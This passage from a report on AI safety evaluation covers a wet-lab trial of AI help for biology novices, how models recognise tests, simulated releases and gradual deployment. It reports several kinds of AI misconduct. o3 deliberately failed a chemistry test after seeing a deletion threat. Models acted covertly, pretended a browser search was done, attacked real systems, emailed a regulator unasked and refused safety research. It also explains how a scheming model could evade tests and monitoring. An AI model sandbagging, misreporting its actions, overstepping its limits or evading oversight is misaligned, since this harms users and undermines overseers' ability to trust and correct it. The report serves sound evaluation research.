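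In newer tests, models work as agents on longer tasks, and the results vary widely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. A robot running scripts by an OpenAI model also produced the intended result in three laboratory checks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real experiments and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40 percent of the marking criteria. These criteria reflected what the laboratory had actually decided, which may not always have been the only good choice. Even so, the low scores suggest that models do much better when somebody has already defined the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) similarly warns that benchmarks built from images in scientific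 papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

Other tests include a human user. Scale Labs and its partners gave novices computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models, but users evidently can fail to draw on a good deal of a model's ability.

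In a planning exercise, novices write a plan for making a dangerous pathogen, and assessors mark it. The AI company Reflection ran one to compare its model Beam with a competitor, Kimi K3, using a marking scheme that covered 14 parts of a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was small and one result was an outlier, so the exercise is a weak basis for ruling out help from either model. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the exercise also did not test manual skill, access to materials, or what the novices would have done when something went wrong.

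A laboratory trial includes much of this, using harmless tasks that require similar skills. Trials published before 2026 were very short or had ten or fewer participants.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

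The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks, which together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The team kept the tasks biologically unconnected so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. It gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

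Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It met the threshold among participants who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because people who stay to the end may differ between the groups. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

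So few people completed the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing a task without AI, the central estimate raises this to about 14 percent. The interval runs from 7 percent, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 26 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

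### What the result rules out

Almost everybody had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core sequence. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

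| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect most forecasters expected, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on these tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly describes the result as giving "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

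The result is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the completion rate among novices from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would still have been only about 75 percent.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. It supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and it simplified some tasks. But participants could not study at home, work with friends or ask an expert for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Nobody knows which differences matter more. METR (2026), in an essay by one of the trial's organisers, also says it is unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

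### How high scores and poor laboratory results can both be true

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Most of the novices in the trial still failed, although they could use the same model. These results are compatible because the test measured how well the model answered questions written by experts, while the trial measured what novices could do with the model.

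Laboratory work also depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill people learn by doing and watching rather than reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. Experienced scientists seem to have a similar problem. A study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

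The novices struggled with the manual work, but they also got wrong answers from the models. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many novices couldn't spot these errors, though an expert might have. Participants who used AI more did no better at the cell task than those who used it less, and 40 percent of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work.

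*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempts, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

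The 41 percent may overstate the novices' technique, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis matters for how long the trial's result is likely to hold, because training a better model can reduce its wrong answers but can't improve novices' manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions. They expect future trials could find more uplift.

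Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction of 7 percent for the AI group if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters made them before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

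### When a surrogate can support a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a developer can use such a test to argue that a model is safe only if success at the test is necessary for the real harm. If people using a model must complete a certain task before they can make a weapon, and nobody can complete that task with the model's help, then the model can't help them make the weapon. But if they can make the weapon without completing the task, their failure at it is little evidence that the model is safe.

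The skills a test measures don't have to be enough to cause the harm. A person might complete every task in the 2025 trial and still be unable to obtain a dangerous pathogen or use it as a weapon. Success in a surrogate test is therefore a warning about a model, but falls well short of proving that the model could cause a catastrophe.

In the 2025 trial, nine novices completed the core sequence, four of them with AI, so a developer can't use the trial to argue that novices are unable to do the work. The developer can argue only that AI does not increase the number who succeed, and the trial was too small to rule out anything but a large increase.

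Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, novices' failures at harder tasks provide little reassurance, because novices may be able to cause the same harm in an easier way.

Machines could also do the laboratory work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 variants of a chemical mixture for making proteins, which a robotic laboratory then tested. People only prepared and loaded the supplies. The project shows that a lack of manual skill need not always be an obstacle, but it does not show that GPT-5 could manage the work in the 2025 trial, because the process it improved was well understood and harmless. A malicious user would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owner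 could check what customers order.

A more immediate problem for the argument is that a trial of novices can't support a claim about trained biologists, who need less help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In planning exercises that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. There seem to be no published laboratory trials with such biologists. Novices are easier to recruit and have more room to improve.

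Testers also have to elicit at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker could. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from hacking, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one kind of software flaw in a first test and 71 percent when other testers gave it better tools. The participants in the 2025 trial had only four hours of general training in using AI, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using versions of a model without safeguards, as this trial did, but they lose it if someone steals or publishes such a version.

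Barnett and Thiergart's condition is right for a developer who wants to say that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, but it is too strict for deciding whether a test is informative. In the forecasting study, the median estimated chance of people causing a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after the trial. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. They treated the trial as relevant evidence even though success in it is not strictly necessary for an outbreak. These estimates are only guesses about an event with few precedents, and the middle half of the original ones ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent.

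### Raising safeguards before the evidence is clear

While this uncertainty lasts, developers can either wait for evidence that a model helps people make weapons before adding safeguards, or add safeguards unless they have good evidence that it doesn't. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make such weapons.

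OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It has also applied the rating as a precaution, without proof that a model could do this. A "High" rating can therefore mean either that OpenAI has found this ability or that its tests can no longer rule it out. People who read the rating as a measurement of ability will sometimes overestimate what the tests found.

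Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, while CB-2 covers help for more capable users with new weapons that could do much more damage. The 2025 trial helps assess CB-1 but is of little use for CB-2. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be harder to organise, partly because success is difficult to define in new research, where testers have no established procedure to compare with. Evaluators therefore have to rely largely on planning exercises and expert opinion to judge that a model is below CB-2.

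The trial suggests that in 2025 the danger from novices was lower than the written tests implied, so developers may have added safeguards earlier than necessary. Even so, the decision wasn't necessarily a mistake. Developers had relied on models doing worse than experts on written tests, and they lost that reassurance before anyone had a better test. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waited for a trial to show serious uplift would have to delay its model or release it unprotected in the meantime, which is why METR argues for building them early. One drawback is that the classifiers sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions, but early use gives developers time to reduce those errors.

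### Trials that take longer than a model lasts

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the team gave participants access to some of them. By the time Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, the models they had tested were already old.

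Money is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and that another biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A small part of that would pay for many such trials, although the lab also has other work. METR considers it harder to find people who can run the trials well. It expects later trials to go faster now that a team has worked out the method, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

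METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months. Developers would test each new model with benchmarks between trials, and the trials would show how far benchmark scores carry over to laboratory work. This would supply some of the bridging evidence that the field lacks, but it would connect written tests only to harmless laboratory tasks. One trial isn't enough because it shows only that high scores went with little uplift in 2025, not how much uplift to expect when scores rise further.

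The plan also assumes that developers can correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. But a company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall other people's copies, so it would need the trial before the release.

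## Testing how AI models behave when they can recognise a test

The novices in the 2025 biology trial knew they were in an experiment. A model may also recognise it is in a test and change its behaviour, which no valve or thruster can do. A gate valve needs the same thrust whether or not anybody is measuring it, so an engineer can ignore any difference between test and service that doesn't affect load, heat or wear. With a model, even a trivial difference could change the result if it lets the model recognise the test.

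A model's ability to recognise a test mainly threatens propensity evaluations. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its developer will trust it too much. Capability evaluations are vulnerable too. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a note warning that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. The testers had contrived the situation, but the result shows that a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

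### Measuring evaluation awareness

Testers mostly measure evaluation awareness in two ways. For a *prompted* measure, they ask a model whether a task was a test, either after showing it a record of an AI doing the task or after it has done the task itself. For a *stated* measure, they search the model's written reasoning and answers for unprompted signs that it suspects a test.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the stated rate (how often a model writes that it suspects a test) as a lower bound on how often it suspects one, because it can do so without writing it down. The prompted rate (how often it spots a test when asked) is probably closer to an upper bound, because the model may not think about the possibility while working.

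A model may be able to recognise tests far more often than it mentions them. O'Brien cites tests by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions. These figures don't show whether the newer model thought about tests less often or only wrote about them less often.

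Researchers can also check the numbers a model computes internally for signs that it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent and stated awareness at a rate of 0.8 percent, according to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

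The broadest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), asked 37 models with openly published weights to sort records of conversations into tests and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

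On another set of prompts, where looking like a test was no longer a sign of being one, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well before fell to about chance. These models had apparently learned only what test prompts usually look like, and would miss a test that looked different. All 37 models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what the larger models can recognise.

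### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert action from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence of cause and effect, though only for one model. Even with the thoughts removed, about three-quarters of the runs contained no covert action.

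Results for the open models were more mixed. One small model firmly refused 16.5 percent of requests when the testers presented them as real and 10.7 percent when they presented them as hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 models a set of harmful requests in four framings, which made 140 comparisons with the plain requests. Only 21 of the differences were statistically significant.

The average effects are also hard to explain if models simply behave well because they detect a test. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the testers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 percent when they added that the situation was real. Perhaps both statements prompted the models to be more careful.

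Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it believed they were simulated. Sometimes the belief seems to make no difference. On a DNA design task, some models speculated about how the grader would judge their work, and some searched the test environment for information about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found no consistent link between this behaviour and the models' scores. Three models got every attempt right, and one of them hardly mentioned grading.

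Nayan and colleagues also checked whether their measures agreed, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. With at most 37 models to compare, they could have missed weak correlations, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any single awareness score. A model that is good at spotting tests doesn't necessarily change its behaviour when it spots one.

### Simulating a release with real conversations

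In July 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses real conversations in place of invented tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes details that identify the users, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
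2. The new model writes the next reply, using software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its rate in the simulation is the forecast for the new model after release.
5. Once the model is in use, the same grader examines real conversations with it, and the team compares the rates with the forecasts.

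The procedure resembles the White Sands test, in which engineers fired a Starliner thruster in the same sequence as on a real flight. The last step is unusual among AI safety tests because it directly compares the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in service.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding those from business customers and those with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

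OpenAI usually tests for forbidden content with prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts were almost useless for predicting how the rate of misbehaviour would change in real use. When a real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they gave the right direction 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the simulation. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those the prompts didn't cover, the simulation gave the right direction for 84 percent of such changes.

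The simulation's forecasts of the actual rates were rougher. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts therefore separated common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but a correlation can be this high even when a forecast is several times too low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

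The team had also predicted that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine.

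A developer can't use this pattern to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. But the simulation can sometimes reveal a new problem, which a forecast of no change never can. GPT-5.1 had introduced a new misbehaviour called *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The team later found this behaviour when it ran its audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1.

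### Why the simulated environment caused the largest errors

Calculator hacking was also the behaviour that the simulation predicted least accurately. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

An error like this could arise because people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had discussed with the earlier model, or because the software that generated the simulated replies differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own real conversations.

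As a made-up example, suppose the model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies on the old openings, 12 times on the new ones, and 30 times in real use. Changing the openings multiplies the rate by only 1.2. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same in real use as in the test with new openings.

In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This makes sense because the openings were real, but the team had to imitate everything after them. Browser misuse, for example, depends heavily on how the simulated browser works. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the error came from generating the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected.

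Tools pose a more lasting problem, because when a model reads a file or contacts a website, the result depends on the state of a computer or network at that moment. A programming session can involve hundreds of such steps, so recreating all the conditions they depend on is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

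OpenAI therefore had a second model invent the results of the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' programming sessions, and gave the second model several things to work from:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model took the same step
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run harmless commands
- a database of results that tools had returned in other sessions
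- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To check the result, another language model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation was made without these aids, and 49.5 percent of the time when it was made with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that a more capable judge would also fail to tell them apart.

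Using real conversations also greatly reduced evaluation awareness. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model follows its developers' intentions, it mentioned being in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. All measured rates for simulated conversations were within 2.6 times those for real ones.

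The method has other limits. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Outside testers lack OpenAI's private records. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the simulation's predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9 percent of the time. This was better than chance, but too unreliable for an outsider to contradict a developer with much confidence.

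### Ordinary tasks and suspicious ones

Deployment simulation samples what people already do with a model. Developers also want to know what a model would do in rare, high-stakes situations, and they usually have to invent tests for these.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the tool results, in software the team built to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

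The software imitated ordinary work well. The team reran in the simulation tasks that AISI's staff had given to Claude, then asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The models did about as well as guessing, and the best got 62 percent right. But the sabotage tests still seemed more like tests to the models than real sessions did. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between models recognising a test because the environment is unrealistic and recognising it because the task is unusual.

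When the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the result may still represent the model's behaviour in real use, because the same task would make it just as suspicious there. This argument works only for tasks that models are given in real use. If developers don't yet give models a task, nobody can compare how a model handles it in the test with how it handles it in use.

The team found no sabotage. An automatic grader had flagged some runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Two of the models often refused to help with the research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it could reason before answering. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is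 confident nobody will notice.

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside real deployment software, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. Another model still generated the user's messages and the results of commands. Each tested model then compared a record of a test with a record of real use and chose the more realistic one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time.

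| Model | Chose the test as more realistic: standard simulation | Chose the test as more realistic: inside real deployment software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In a second technique, a copy of the tested model criticised each step of the simulation and suggested how to make it more convincing. Combining the two techniques raised the figure for GPT-5.5 to 9 percent, still far below half.

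Most of these tests involved unusual, high-stakes tasks, but the problem remained when the team re-created ordinary programming tasks. Neither technique alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to choose the simulation as much as 20 percent of the time. The older models AISI tested performed close to chance on a similar comparison, so newer models are probably better at spotting simulations, although the two teams used different software and different records. OpenAI's result was much closer to 50 percent, but it could copy from the original session, and the real and simulated versions that its judge compared differed only in the final turn.

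More realistic tests also produced different misbehaviour. The standard tests often gave Sonnet 4.6 an openly harmful request, which it refused. It complied more often when the second technique hid the harm inside routine work, so the standard tests had made it look too safe. GPT-5.5 looked less safe in the standard tests than in the realistic ones. Its worst behaviour in the standard tests was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests didn't create the crises that provoked this.

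With the second technique, each improvement in realism tends to move the test further from the situation the testers wanted to study. The technique also lets a copy of the tested model help design the test, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model took advantage of this.

### Robots in a simulator

A model that controls a robot could injure someone directly, but developers have mostly tested such models with text. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, the robot had to clear away a knife, and the only free surface was a child's toy box. Each task came in six forms, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

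The models acted dangerously in 14 percent of episodes in chat and 47 percent in the simulator. Only the three models with openly published weights got worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 percent to 80 percent, while the three closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable increase. Chat was therefore a very poor substitute for robot control with some models and a reasonable one with others. The difference could not be predicted from the chat results, in which DeepSeek's model looked as safe as OpenAI's.

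In 73 percent of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so most of the failures did not come from missing it.

Where Alt could read the models' reasoning, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of episodes that needed only a single answer and in 6 percent of those with continuous control. All three open models were less likely to act dangerously when they suspected a test. DeepSeek's model did so in 24 percent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it didn't. Part of this difference may arise because models suspected a test more often in the single-answer episodes, where they behaved better anyway. In one episode, DeepSeek's model guessed that it was in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to obey, and mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid.

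The simulator's liquids, glass and fabric still don't behave quite like real ones. Alt wants to repeat the experiments with a physical robot. Anyone who did so would presumably replace the bleach and acid with something harmless, so that test would also differ from real use.

### The safe-to-dangerous argument

Replacing the acid is an example of a general difficulty called the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. Before release, the developer doesn't know whether a model would cause harm, so a responsible test has to limit the harm the model can do. These limits have to be looser after release for the model to be useful, because a model that can do real work on code, money or machinery can also damage them. Making the test more realistic can't remove this difference, and a sufficiently capable model could use it to work out whether it is being tested.

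A model with hidden aims would not have to recognise every test. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only when it was certain that the situation was real. The main danger therefore depends on how often the model can be certain that it is in real use, which an average recognition rate, such as AISI's 80 percent, doesn't measure.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* argues that developers can't directly measure how aware a model is of being tested without releasing it, and can't safely release it until they know that it isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims.

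The argument's logic seems sound, but it doesn't establish how serious the problem is today. The problem requires a model that has something to hide and can recognise its situation, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely try to game their tests. The gap between safe and dangerous situations also varies. In an ordinary chat, the model only writes text, so a tester can make the test safe by not sending the reply to anyone. This may be one reason OpenAI's simulated conversations triggered so little suspicion. The gap is much wider for an agent that can delete a company's files, and developers are giving models more of this kind of access.

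### Relying on the limits of a model's ability

One response is to show that a model isn't capable enough to tell a test from real use. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes that trusted people try to do this with the help of language models. If they fail, a model with about the ability of a human expert would probably fail too. Trusted people can study the dangerous setting without the risk of an untrusted model exploring it.

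This approach gives testers a concrete task, and they can improve the test each time the people recognise it. But it works only if the model is no better than the people at recognising tests. Models already outperform experts on some written biology tests while doing badly at other work, so a model that is roughly human-level on average could be much better than people at this. According to the proposal, a model well beyond human ability would probably recognise the tests anyway.

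Developers could also keep information about evaluations out of the training data, a remedy discussed in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*. This would probably delay the point at which models recognise tests, but it can't stop a capable model from working out for itself that it is being tested.

### Examining the model's internals

A second response is to look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, instead of relying on what it writes. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple statistical test that detects a pattern in the model's internal numbers. They can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to recognising a test in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

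These methods can detect what a model's answers don't show. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts until models could no longer tell tests from real use in their answers, but probes of the models' internals could still separate the two almost perfectly. A tester who relied on the answers would have wrongly concluded that the models had lost the distinction.

Apollo argues that outside testers should therefore get access to models' internal numbers and to any tools developers use to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo tests models itself and would benefit from this access, but its case is strong. If a developer can suppress awareness in its own tests and outsiders can't, the outsiders' tests of the same model will be less valid.

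The safe-to-dangerous problem also applies to probes. Researchers build and check probes with examples of tests and real use, but before a release they have no examples of the new model in real use. A probe that works on past records might miss a pattern that the model forms only when it can do serious harm. Suppressing a pattern may also change more than the model's awareness of being tested, which would create another difference between the test and real use.

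### Releasing a model gradually

Developers can also treat the first part of a release as a test, accepting that no test before release is fully convincing. They give the model to a few users or allow it only limited actions, monitor what it does, and loosen these limits if nothing goes wrong. Each stage tests the model under full operating conditions for the uses it allows, because the users and consequences are real.

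Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model will hold 10 million conversations a day after a full release and misbehave in a certain way in one of every 100,000. A full release would produce about 100 cases on the first day. A release to 1 percent of users would produce about one a day, with a 95 percent chance of at least one within three days. If monitoring catches the misbehaviour, the developer can stop the release after a few cases.

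If the failure happens only once in 10 million conversations, the limited release would take 100 days on average to produce one case. If the failure is catastrophic, even one case is too many. Gradual release therefore suits failures that are fairly common and repairable.

Gradual release is also weaker against a deceptive model. The developer deliberately limits what can go wrong in the early stages, so they differ from full service in the same way that a test does. A model could behave well until it had enough access to do serious damage. Gradual release makes each increase in risk smaller, but the developer still has to give the model that access at some point.

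The method also depends on effective monitoring. OpenAI's graders rely partly on reading a model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. O'Brien wants stronger monitoring after release because pre-release tests are becoming less reliable. He cites a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods.

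Early users are taking part in a safety test, whether or not they know it, and an agent's mistakes can also affect people who never chose to use it. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing the agent to its own staff first, as OpenAI does with its programming agents. But the developer's own systems may be among the most dangerous places to try an untrusted model, because a model that sabotaged safety research there could weaken the tests of every later model.

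## How to decide whether a full-condition test is worth it

When a developer gives a new model to its own staff first, it accepts some danger in return for better evidence. The committee that advised against a $250 million test of the F-22 weighed a similar trade-off, mostly by judgment. *Value-of-information* theory, which Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966), makes such judgments explicit. Under this theory, a test is worth only as much as its results improve a decision, so a test that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however realistic it is.

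### A rule with seven numbers

Suppose a component has passed its surrogate tests and will go into service unless somebody finds a fault. A full-condition test is then worth running if

**p × d × (L − R) > C + q × H**

The left side is the loss the test is expected to prevent, and the right side is the test's expected cost, including the harm it might do. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

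| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious fault that the surrogates missed | 2% |
| d | Chance that the full test finds it | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if the fault appears in service | 5,000 |
| R | Cost of repairing it beforehand | 50 |
| C | Cost of the test | 40 |
| q | Chance that the test does serious harm | 0.5% |
| H | Size of that harm | 1,000 |

The benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × 4,950, or about $79 million. The cost is 40 + 0.005 × 1,000, or $45 million, so the test is worth running. It would not be worth running if p were below about 1.1 percent.

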